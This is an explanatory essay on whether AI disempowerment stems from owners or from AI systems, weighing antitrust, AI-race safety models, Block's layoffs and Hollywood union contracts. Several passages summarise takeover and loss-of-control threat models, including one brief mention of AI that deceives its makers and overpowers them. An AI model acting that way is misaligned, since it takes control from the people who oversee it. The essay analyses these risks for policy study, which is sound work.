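# Remedies for human disempowerment by AI: restraining the owners or controlling the systems

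## What are the two diagnoses, and why do their remedies differ?

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when most people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes as AI takes over work and decisions that used to need them. Those who worry about it disagree over where the power goes. According to the owner-power diagnosis, it becomes concentrated among the people and companies who own AI and direct its use. The AI-power diagnosis holds that it passes to AI systems, or to institutions that run on them, so that eventually no human holds it, including the owners.

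People who fear the owners tend to propose antitrust enforcement, stronger bargaining power for workers, public AI and data rights. Antitrust enforcement restrains or breaks up monopolies. Workers win better terms when they can credibly threaten to withhold something an employer needs. Public AI means computing power, models or services that the public funds and can hold to account. Data rights are legal claims over how people's data and creative work are used, including to train AI. People who fear the systems tend to propose alignment and oversight requirements. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what some person or group intends. An oversight requirement is a legal duty to have reviewers, auditors or regulators check AI systems or the companies that build them.

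### One company, read two ways

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, announced that he would cut about 4,000 jobs, reducing its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Fortune (2026) reported that he tied the cuts directly to AI tools Block was building and using. Block's gross profit was growing when he announced the cuts, and in the latest quarter it had risen 24% on the year, according to a second Fortune (2026) article.

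Weeks later, Dorsey published an essay with Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and the lead independent director on Block's board. NDTV's *No Need For Middle Management* quotes its line "There is no need for a permanent middle-management layer". According to Payments Dive, they argue that a company moves as fast as its information does and that hierarchy slows information down. In Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast episode about the plan, the two men discuss replacing the usual pyramid-shaped organisation chart with a circle that has AI at the centre and people at the edge. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the essay describes the goal as "a company built as an intelligence (or mini-AGI)". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

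Someone who holds the owner-power diagnosis will ask who decided and who gained. Dorsey, a cofounder and the chairman, announced the cuts and wrote the plan for the managers with a director who is also a venture capitalist. In November Block reported adjusted operating income of $923 million for the third quarter, up from $480 million a year earlier, and its shares rose 7% in late trading, according to CNA's *Block lifts profit outlook on Cash App strength, reaches preliminary DOJ settlement* (2026). The owners did well after the cuts, but it is harder to say how much the cuts contributed. Spending on product development fell 11%, which International Business Times Australia's *Block Shares Jump on ASX After Third-Quarter Beat* attributes to the smaller workforce. But gross profit grew 22% to $3.24 billion, an increase of roughly $580 million, which is more than the whole rise in adjusted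 operating income. Without the adjustments, operating income rose only 5%.

Someone who holds the AI-power diagnosis will focus on the system at the centre of the circle. If it gathers the information, assigns the tasks and reports on progress, then what Dorsey knows about Block comes through that system. Middle managers can obstruct a chief executive, but they can also tell him that his dashboard is wrong, and Dorsey proposes to do without them. Competitors may feel obliged to follow him, though other companies have not always cited AI as their reason for removing management layers. Fortune mentions that Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs to "remove organizational layers" and that Meta's AI team now has one manager for every fifty employees.

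This second reading is for now mostly a forecast. People Matters reports that Block describes itself as in the early stages of having AI coordinate work, track projects and assign tasks, and nothing suggests that Dorsey could not reverse course. Some analysts even doubt that AI explains the layoffs. Tech Brew (2026) reports their charge of "AI-washing", or attributing cuts to AI when they have other causes, and notes their point that Block had earlier tripled its headcount. If they are right, the AI-power reading loses most of its support. The owner-power reading is barely affected, since an owner who uses AI as a pretext can still fire 4,000 people.

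### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the AI-power diagnosis. It argues that humanity could lose its influence gradually, without any AI system trying to take it. Most accounts of AI risk instead involve a sudden loss of control, in which a system deceives its makers and then overpowers them.

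Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, but that nothing in the nature of these institutions guarantees this. People steer them in two ways. Explicit control covers what people do on purpose, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing one product over another. Implicit control comes from the institutions' need for people. A government that lives on income tax and recruits its soldiers from the population has reason to keep that population educated and reasonably content, whatever the government's motives. Markets also depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People have money to spend mainly because others will pay for their work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control does more than explicit control,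 and that people underrate it because they have never had to live without it.

Suppose AI does most labour and thinking better or more cheaply than people do. People can no longer rely on wages for money to spend. A state that taxes AI profits, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to oil-rich states, has less reason to invest in its citizens. Machines that police the streets will not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies have so far died out when they ruined the communities that held them, but an ideology that AI systems can spread among themselves has no such limit. Where an institution already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more efficiently than human staff did.

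Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions can't be relied on to check each other, because influence between them runs in any direction. Voters can correct the state and the state can correct the market, but a company that profits from replacing people can also spend the profits lobbying for rules that let it replace more of them. Even well-meant corrections move the problem somewhere else. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes.

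People would go along with this mostly because of competition. A firm that insists on close human supervision will be slower and more expensive than one that does not. Employers of people must also pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards, while AI involves few comparable costs. Even before AI is ready to take over a skill, firms that expect it to do so stop training people in that skill, and people stop learning it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified wage curve, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which pay rises while automation is partial and then collapses before automation is complete. If the real economy follows anything like that curve, we can infer very little about later wages from good wages in the early years.

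This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what somebody told it to do. A purchasing system might find the cheapest supplier, a drafting system might write the amendment a lobbyist asked for, and a benefits system might clear its backlog by the end of each week. People can still end up with less say over the overall result, because nobody gave any of the systems the job of preserving that say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. (They also use the word "alignment" for institutions, to mean the degree to which an economy or a state satisfies what people want.) This complicates the usual pairing of diagnosis and remedy, because the best-known technical remedy is only a partial one under the most familiar account of how all humans might lose power.

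A version of the paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under a title that begins with the word *Position*. The label is fair, because the paper argues from historical comparison and incentives, not experiments. Its most doubtful step is the inference that people will have less influence over institutions that need them less. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, but politicians still court them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so nobody has yet seen the vote preserve people's influence in a state that doesn't need them. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves the claim hard to confirm or refute.

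### Comfortable or destitute

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the outcome, and the distinction is useful under either diagnosis.

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP drifts toward zero, and people live on investments, state transfers or a basic income. Elections continue, but politicians turn to AI systems for advice on what to legislate, how to word it and what the existing law is. Human art may flourish but remain marginal in a culture that machines mostly produce. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America today, which have new means of expression but little influence in the states around them.

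In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure their basic needs even though the economy around them is enormous. AI operations might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure needed for ordinary human goods because other customers pay better. Some things could still be very cheap, such as entertainment and drugs that produce pleasant states of mind.

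Proposals that only provide income, such as a monthly government payment, prevent absolute disempowerment if the income is large enough. They do nothing about relative disempowerment and could deepen it, because whoever sends the payment gains power over everyone who receives it. A population living comfortably on the goodwill of five companies would likewise avoid absolute but not relative disempowerment.

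### Who chooses how AI gets used

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) state the owner-power diagnosis plainly in *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. They think whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether the unaccountable power of OpenAI, which makes it, is good for society.

Their explanation starts with the data and computing power needed to build AI. Around 2012 it became clear that existing algorithms improved greatly with more of both. The big technology companies had the most data and computing power, as well as the money to hire the researchers, and the field developed around methods that suited them. Newcomers still depend on those companies for cloud computing and access to customers. Brennan and colleagues list Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main firms, and add that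 Microsoft backs OpenAI while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. When the American government asked a court to make Google give up its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take the offer as a sign that even a famous start-up cannot reach the public at scale without infrastructure built by a big technology company.

The employers, sellers and public agencies that deploy AI also gain power. Shops and ride services use personal data to set a separate price for each customer. Managers use software to monitor staff and direct their work. Immigration authorities use it against people who have little chance to contest the result. Brennan and colleagues write that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us", and that the productivity gains go to companies rather than to workers or the public. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson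 make a similar argument over a longer span of history. They argue that people choose the direction a technology takes, and that whether most people gain from it depends on who gets to choose.

Brennan and colleagues say outright that the danger exists whether or not AI works well. This is plausible, since a welfare office can wrongly cut off a family with a poor model as easily as with an excellent one. In June 2025 they also made the separate claim that the industry was a bubble with no profitable use in sight. If that claim turns out to be false, the owners will be richer than Brennan and colleagues expected, which makes their main worry more pressing.

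They largely leave out the possibility that owners might lose control too. They regard predictions of AGI as a story that makes the companies' plans look inevitable, and complain that attention is wasted on "hypothetical worlds". Their diagnosis therefore assumes that somebody remains in charge. That seems right for now, and they can point to more than a decade of automated decisions in hiring, banking and criminal justice, whereas Kulveit and colleagues have to rely mainly on extrapolation. But a record of how people have used limited systems is weak evidence about what happens when systems do most of the work, including supervising other systems.

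### Can both be right?

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) had discussed the two dangers together before either text appeared, and traced both to one cause, the increasing agency of algorithmic systems. The paper calls a system more agentic the more it can reach a goal without being told how, affect the world without a human in between, act as if it had a definite objective, and make decisions that build on each other over a long period. For example, a system that produces a literature review when given only the topic is more agentic than a search engine that helps a person compile one.

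As systems become more agentic, institutions can delegate larger tasks to them. Chan and colleagues see two ways a community could then lose its capacity to govern itself. In the first, power diffuses away from all humans. One group after another delegates a central function because it benefits from doing so, and no group considers its own contribution to the risk large enough to worry about. The resulting systems are hard to control because it is hard to specify the right objective and because a system that behaved well in training may behave differently elsewhere. They are also hard to understand. Drawing on the philosopher Seth Lazar, Chan and colleagues treat understanding as part of self-government, because people cannot meaningfully consent to decisions whose reasons they do not know.

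Power may also concentrate in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", a loose circle of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors. Large industrial laboratories produce most of the large-scale results in AI, so they will probably deploy the most agentic systems and profit most from them. As these systems become able to handle more tasks, from running a business to setting economic policy, more work would depend on the elite's products.

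Chan and colleagues argue that describing a system as agentic does not absolve anyone of responsibility, a point both camps could use. They compare this to employment law, which can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and they insist that handing decisions to AI would be the result of human choices. Someone who accepts the AI-power diagnosis can therefore still hold the owners responsible for bringing the situation about.

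The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines three conditions that help distinguish the two dangers. Domination is illegitimate power over other people's actions. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a decent life, including food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of all human influence over the direction of civilisation, so humanity is not disenfranchised in his sense if a single dictator decides everything. Human owners can dominate and incapacitate people, but only the AI-power diagnosis predicts disenfranchisement. Bales wrote about AI systems that actively seize power, which Kulveit and colleagues do not require, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He also concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, for which the case is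 speculative.

On one view, the two dangers are stages of a single process. Owners use AI to replace their staff, and for a time they gain power because fewer people can refuse them. But executives who review every decision lose business to competitors who let the system decide, and eventually the owners hold shares in companies they no longer direct. Most of these steps come from Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI labour to be too fast, extensive and complex for close supervision. They also cite Beren Millidge's point that owning capital does not secure anyone's position during rapid technological growth. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which was dominant when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

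The aristocrats lost to other people, so their example supports the claim that today's owners may not be tomorrow's, but it isn't evidence about a world in which nobody owns anything that matters. The pressure to delegate also varies, and a company without serious rivals can keep humans involved. Owners who see that they are losing control have good reason to try to stop it, and more means than most people. The first stage could lead to the second, and one can see at Block how that might begin, but neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues show that it does.

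If control eventually passes from the owners to the systems, the timing of a remedy matters a great deal. While owners are in charge, people can sue them, tax them, strike against them or vote to restrain them. Later, there may be no one to use these measures against, so people who mainly fear the systems have a reason to care about the power of owners now. A remedy that only replaces one set of owners with a better one may do little more than delay the loss of control.

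### Four tests for a remedy

Antitrust, bargaining power, public AI and data rights address owner power by moving power from some people to others. Alignment and oversight requirements are meant to keep power with people rather than AI systems, but they don't determine which people hold it. If engineers made Block's system obey Dorsey perfectly, they would solve a problem under the AI-power diagnosis but might worsen one under the owner-power diagnosis.

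A remedy works under both diagnoses if it reduces disempowerment whichever diagnosis is right and does not make the other problem much worse. The same four questions help test whether any remedy meets this standard.

1. Does it help if the systems obey their owners? Here the instructions are the problem, so the remedy has to give people outside the company some hold over those who issue them.
2. Does it help if the systems do not obey, or if the owners lose control too? This includes the quiet case from Kulveit and colleagues, in which every system follows its instructions and nobody can steer the result.
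3. Does it worsen the other problem? A more obedient system can make its owner more powerful, and a larger number of rival companies can mean more pressure to delegate.
4. Does it last once human labour is worth less? Many protections work because somebody powerful still needs ordinary people to turn up. Block's remaining 6,000 employees could do the company real damage by walking out, and the plan that Dorsey and Botha published would probably make that damage smaller.

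## Would antitrust enforcement against AI companies return power to the public?

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, deals with companies that can raise prices, worsen their terms or keep rivals out without losing much business. Having this market power is usually legal, but the law forbids some ways of getting and keeping it, such as paying distributors to shut out competitors, and lets regulators stop mergers that would create it. The European Union and Britain have also passed newer laws that impose duties on a few very large technology companies, whether or not they have broken any rule.

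If the problem is the power of AI companies' owners, antitrust laws could help in two ways. Customers who can switch to a competitor get better terms, and a smaller company has less money to spend on influencing government. So far, though, enforcement has mostly helped rival companies.

### Where the market power sits

An AI assistant on a phone depends on at least four markets. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, which rents out data centres full of these chips. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Applications such as search engines, office programs and the assistants themselves bring the models to users.

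A strong position in one market can help a company win another. Google makes Android, which runs on the phones of about 60% of users in the European Union. It can therefore give its own assistant, Gemini, more access to the phone than a rival with an equally good model gets.

Merger control and structural separation are two of the four main tools that antitrust enforcers have. Merger control lets a regulator block a purchase, or attach conditions to it, before it happens, but it does not address power that a company built without buying anyone. Structural separation can address that power by forcing a company to sell a business or a shareholding. For example, an enforcer might make a cloud provider sell its stake in a model developer.

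Some antitrust remedies restrict a company's conduct without breaking it up. Under a non-discrimination duty, a cloud provider would have to offer outside developers the same chips at the same prices as its own developers. Under an interoperability duty, the maker of an operating system has to let rivals' software work with it as well as its own software does. Limits on exclusive deals stop a company from paying phone makers or browser makers to carry only its product.

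### The cases against Google and Microsoft

The American case over Google's search engine has tested several of these tools. The Justice Department sued in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through contracts with companies such as Apple. According to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*, his final order of September 2025 requires Google to give competitors some of its raw search data and bans exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine and AI products. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android, and he let it keep paying to be the default search engine on new devices.

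The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not yet had to hand over any data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) explains that a technical committee had yet to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the criteria for deciding which companies qualify. Google wants AI companies excluded, arguing that they are "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history". Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026) reports that the committee told the judge in November that Google could feasibly share search results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", the practice of basing a chatbot's answers on retrieved material such as search results. That restriction could remove much of an AI company's reason for wanting the results.

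Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned. The enforcers want the appeal court to stop Google sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states as saying that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". According to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026), the court will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the Justice Department sued.

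The European Union moved faster because it did not have to prove that Google had done anything wrong. Its Digital Markets Act imposes standing duties on large platforms it classes as "gatekeepers". On 16 July 2026, less than six months after opening proceedings, the European Commission adopted two binding decisions specifying what Google must do. One covers 11 Android features that matter for AI services, as the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out. From July 2027, users will be able to wake a competing assistant by voice and have it book a taxi, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026). The other decision requires Google to share search data from January 2027, and chatbots that offer search can receive it.

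PPC Land notes that decisions of this kind carry no fine because they do not assess whether Google has broken the law. A written duty also does not guarantee a working product. *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown, counts 56 formal interoperability requests to a single mobile platform, none of which had led to a working technical solution.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA set rules for Microsoft's conduct. About 20 million people in Britain use this software each month. The CMA wants to know whether customers can freely choose their AI tools and whether other providers can compete on equal terms with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft rejects the CMA's view and calls its products open and interoperable. The CMA will decide by February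 2027, according to *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* in The Indian Express.

The CMA is also watching cloud services, where Amazon and Microsoft no longer charge customers to move their data to another provider. It wants them to do more and may still open a formal investigation. None of these cases concerns Nvidia's position in chips.

### Partners that own each other

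Large technology companies also own shares in frontier developers. *The "Safety" Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, with rights to its intellectual property until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030. It also reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, Google's parent company Alphabet, which has also invested in Anthropic, booked about $28.7 billion in AI-related paper gains. Amazon and Google therefore profit when Anthropic does well, though Google also competes with it.

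In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exclusive terms. The developers had also agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change provider and for other companies to get computing power and engineers. They also warned that the partnerships could give the investors sensitive information that others lack. They did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

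Merger control often misses deals in which nobody buys a whole company. Microsoft hired almost all the staff of the start-up Inflection, including its chief executive, and took a licence to its technology. The CMA reviewed the deal under its merger rules and cleared it, while the European Commission found that it lacked jurisdiction. The chair of the FTC has said that regulators should review such deals in advance, but Mayer Brown reports that American enforcers had not acted against one by November 2026.

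### Who gains if enforcement succeeds?

If the enforcers won all these cases, someone with an Android phone could choose among assistants that work equally well on it, and a firm that dislikes Copilot could use another assistant without giving up Word or Excel. This would give people some influence over AI companies, because a company whose customers can leave has to take some notice of what they want.

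Competition gives influence to whoever chooses the product. An employer picks the software that monitors its warehouse staff, and a benefits office picks the system that assesses claims. Competition among five suppliers may get the employer a better price, but it does nothing for the workers and may hurt them if the suppliers compete by offering stricter monitoring. A wider choice of suppliers therefore does not address Brennan and colleagues' complaint about this kind of case, which is that AI is used on people more than by them.

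The Google remedies also show how power can move from one large company to another. They would directly benefit rival search engines and, if the courts agree, companies such as OpenAI. Two strong companies are better than one for anyone who has to bargain with them, but neither has to answer to the public. Structural separation, which Mehta refused to order, would do more because it reduces the wealth and information that a single board controls.

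Antitrust should withstand the fall in the value of labour better than strikes would, since it depends on courts and regulators rather than on employers needing workers. But if most people lose their wages and have no other income, companies will compete for the business of other companies and of people who still have money.

### Would more competitors take more risks?

Antitrust could do harm if AI systems themselves are taking power from people and competition makes developers less careful about keeping control of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this danger.

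Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and m and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when m is large, but when m is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0 a team is equally happy whoever succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

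Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/m. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/m. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

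s = m/(n × e), capped at 1,

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With m = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose one fifth and run an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.4, two teams take full precautions and run no risk, because 1/(2 × 0.4) is greater than 1. Five teams then run a 50% risk, the same as two teams with an enmity of 1. In this formula, enmity therefore matters at least as much as the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared technology and common aims. They also suggest encouraging groups to merge, which is roughly the opposite of what antitrust enforcers do.

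A company that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival wins, so it should be less hostile to that rival. If a regulator made Google sell its stake in Anthropic, Google would have less influence over Anthropic but more reason to want it to lose.

Even in this model, adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams cut safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With m = 6 and e = 0.5, the formula for this case gives a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. At m = 1, adding teams raises the risk, as it usually does in this model.

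The model also makes strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, only the winner can cause a disaster, no team can react to what the others do during the race, and no law punishes a careless team. It also assumes that the only drawback of taking precautions is a lower chance of winning, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution.

### What later models add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops several of these assumptions and still finds that extra competitors increase the risk. In the model, each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. Each company therefore goes faster for its own full benefit but takes only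 part of the resulting danger into account. In Gan's illustrative figures, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The results also depend on how the hazard is counted. In the main version, adding a company creates no extra danger unless companies speed up as a result. If every new company brings its own hazard, each may slow down when rivals arrive, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five. Gan also gives each additional company its own full supply of computing power, which fits a new entrant better than a break-up, where two successors would have to divide the existing chips. Gan cites a model of that situation by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues,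 in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

Other economists are more hopeful that rivals can restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, becomes possible once the leading company's capability moves ahead of safety. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race at full speed, and they can hold back without a regulator or a formal agreement. This requires them to know how high the risk is. The paper also does not examine what a third or fourth company would do.

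Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because one can build up a large lead before the other responds. The results differ because the models treat timing differently. In the older model, a team that learns it has a close rival can respond only by cutting its own safety, while in the newer one it can keep pausing as long as the rival does. AI companies watch each other over years, so the newer model's assumption seems closer to their situation.

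There is little direct experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a short, simplified race and linked unsafe choices to being behind. The finding came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment did not vary the competitive structure, so it does not show whether five competitors behave worse than two.

### A pledge that depended on the competition

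A change in Anthropic's safety policy is a clearer sign that the pressure is real. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

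This resembles the case in *Racing to the Precipice* where every team knows the others' capabilities. In that case, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Anthropic has not gone nearly that far, and a company may cite competition to justify what it wanted to do anyway. But the pledge was good for Anthropic's reputation, so the company gave something up by dropping it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure across the industry, where a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

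Anthropic changed its policy in a market with only a few frontier developers, so a supporter of antitrust could fairly say that concentration has not prevented a race. The formula gives two teams a 50% risk at full enmity, so avoiding the problem only by reducing the number of teams could mean allowing something close to a monopoly.

### What would a dominant company do?

A monopolist would not necessarily be careful either. It has no rival to beat, but tests still cost money and delay sales, and many of the people whom AI harms are not its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, slow to appear or hard to trace, which is also true for a company without competitors. In Gan's model, if the three companies jointly chose the speed that was best for their combined profits, as a single owner might,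 they would still accept a 6% probability of catastrophe. That is far below 75%, but the calculation leaves out losses to everyone else.

Dominant companies can also use their money to stop governments from making rules. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant links race dynamics to more lobbying by very large AI companies for deregulation. A single comment is weak evidence, but it fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument about companies that lobby with the profits of automation. Breaking up such a company would leave each successor with less to spend. The successors might still lobby together, and a regulator may find it easier to watch three companies than twelve.

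Drug makers offer some hope that competition and safety can coexist. They compete hard to reach the market first, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators require extensive testing before a drug is sold, and a company that sells a harmful one can face expensive lawsuits. The racing models leave out such rules, which AI companies mostly do not face yet. If governments introduced them, an extra competitor would be less of a safety risk. Until then, the racing models are a reason to be careful about adding competitors at the frontier. Some people go further and propose exempting safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law.

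How much the models count against antitrust enforcement depends on which tool is used. Splitting a frontier developer in two, or helping a new one enter, adds a competitor at the frontier. Opening Android to other assistants does not create another company that can train a frontier model, but it gives existing challengers more customers and so more money to spend on the race.

Making it easier for customers to switch might also slow the race. Companies in Gan's model hurry because arriving early improves their odds of winning the prize, and Gan notes that arriving first matters less when customers can move to an AI system released later. With three companies, halving the effect of arrival time on those odds cuts the risk from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one company does. But easier switching would also make a company that pauses for safety tests lose customers sooner, and Gan's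 model does not include the income from serving them.

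## Can people bargain by withholding their work or their data?

Antitrust enforcement gives people some leverage as customers. People also supply companies with labour and data, and they can bargain for better terms by threatening to withhold either. Strikes are the familiar example. A newer one is authors or users refusing to let a company train its models on what they produce.

Whether people withhold their work or their data, a company that can quickly buy a good enough substitute has little reason to negotiate.

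### How a cheap substitute changes a wage

Economists often model a wage as a split of what the worker and the employer gain by dealing with each other. A simple version is

wage = w0 + b × (min(y, c) − w0).

Here w0 is the worker's fallback, what she would get without this job. The value of her work to the employer is y, and the cost of having AI do the same work is c. The employer will not pay more than the lower of y and c, which is why the formula uses the minimum. Her bargaining strength, b, is the share of the gain she can win, from 0 to 1, and a union can raise it.

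For example, suppose her fallback is 40, her work is worth 100 and no AI can do it. With b = 0.5, she earns 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. If a union raises b to 0.8, she earns 88. If AI can do the work for 45, only 5 is left to share, so she earns 42.5, and the union can raise that only to 44. If the cost of AI falls below 40, the employer won't offer a wage as good as her fallback, so the job disappears.

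The union was worth 18 to her before the AI substitute became available and 1.5 afterwards. Better unemployment benefits would raise her fallback and therefore her wage, but the employer would also stop hiring her sooner. With a fallback of 44, she loses her job when AI costs less than 44.

The formula assumes that AI can do the whole job. If AI can do only some of the tasks, it may make her more productive at the rest and raise y. The formula also leaves out that unions raise c as well as b, because an employer can easily replace one striker but not a whole workforce. AI weakens that advantage because, if the company has enough computing power, a system that can replace one claims handler can soon replace all of them.

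Legal rights do not depend directly on how cheap AI becomes. If the law requires a person to approve a dismissal, the employer still needs that approval. But legislators have to pass the law and keep it, so workers have to rely on political support instead of the scarcity of their labor.

### What Hollywood's unions won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, struck for nearly five months in 2023, with generative AI at the centre of the negotiations. The studios were at first unwilling to negotiate about AI, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*.

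The contract that ended the strike states that AI is not a writer. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it must treat her as the first writer and cannot pay her only for a rewrite. It must also tell her when material comes from AI, and it cannot make her use AI, according to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms raise c because a studio that starts from a machine's draft saves nothing on the fee of the writer it then hires. An ordinary pay rise, however, makes the machine's draft look cheaper by comparison.

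The writers got much less on training. They demanded that material under the contract "can't be used to train AI", according to the law firm McGuireWoods, but the 2023 contract only reserves the union's right to argue that such training is prohibited. It also commits the studios to talks, and the WGA has since met every major studio about AI, according to its magazine, Written By.

In April 2026 about 90% of voting WGA members approved a new contract that runs until May 2030 (WGA, 2026). It keeps the earlier terms. According to the WGA summary, studios must now also notify the union in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial generative AI system, and the union can ask to discuss the licence, including any pay for writers. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reports a similar clause for directors. This right to a discussion is weak, but the writers had other uses for their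 leverage. Their health fund was short of money, and the union's president described an industry in contraction.

Actors won a contract limit on AI performers. Producers can use one only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union expects few uses to qualify, though an arbitrator may interpret the phrase to allow more.

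Journalists have won some similar protections. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) describes agreements by the NewsGuild, an American union, that protect its members' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. Few other workers have both a strong union and an employer that cannot replace them, as the writers did in 2023. Even the writers' contract does not require studios to make as many programmes as before.

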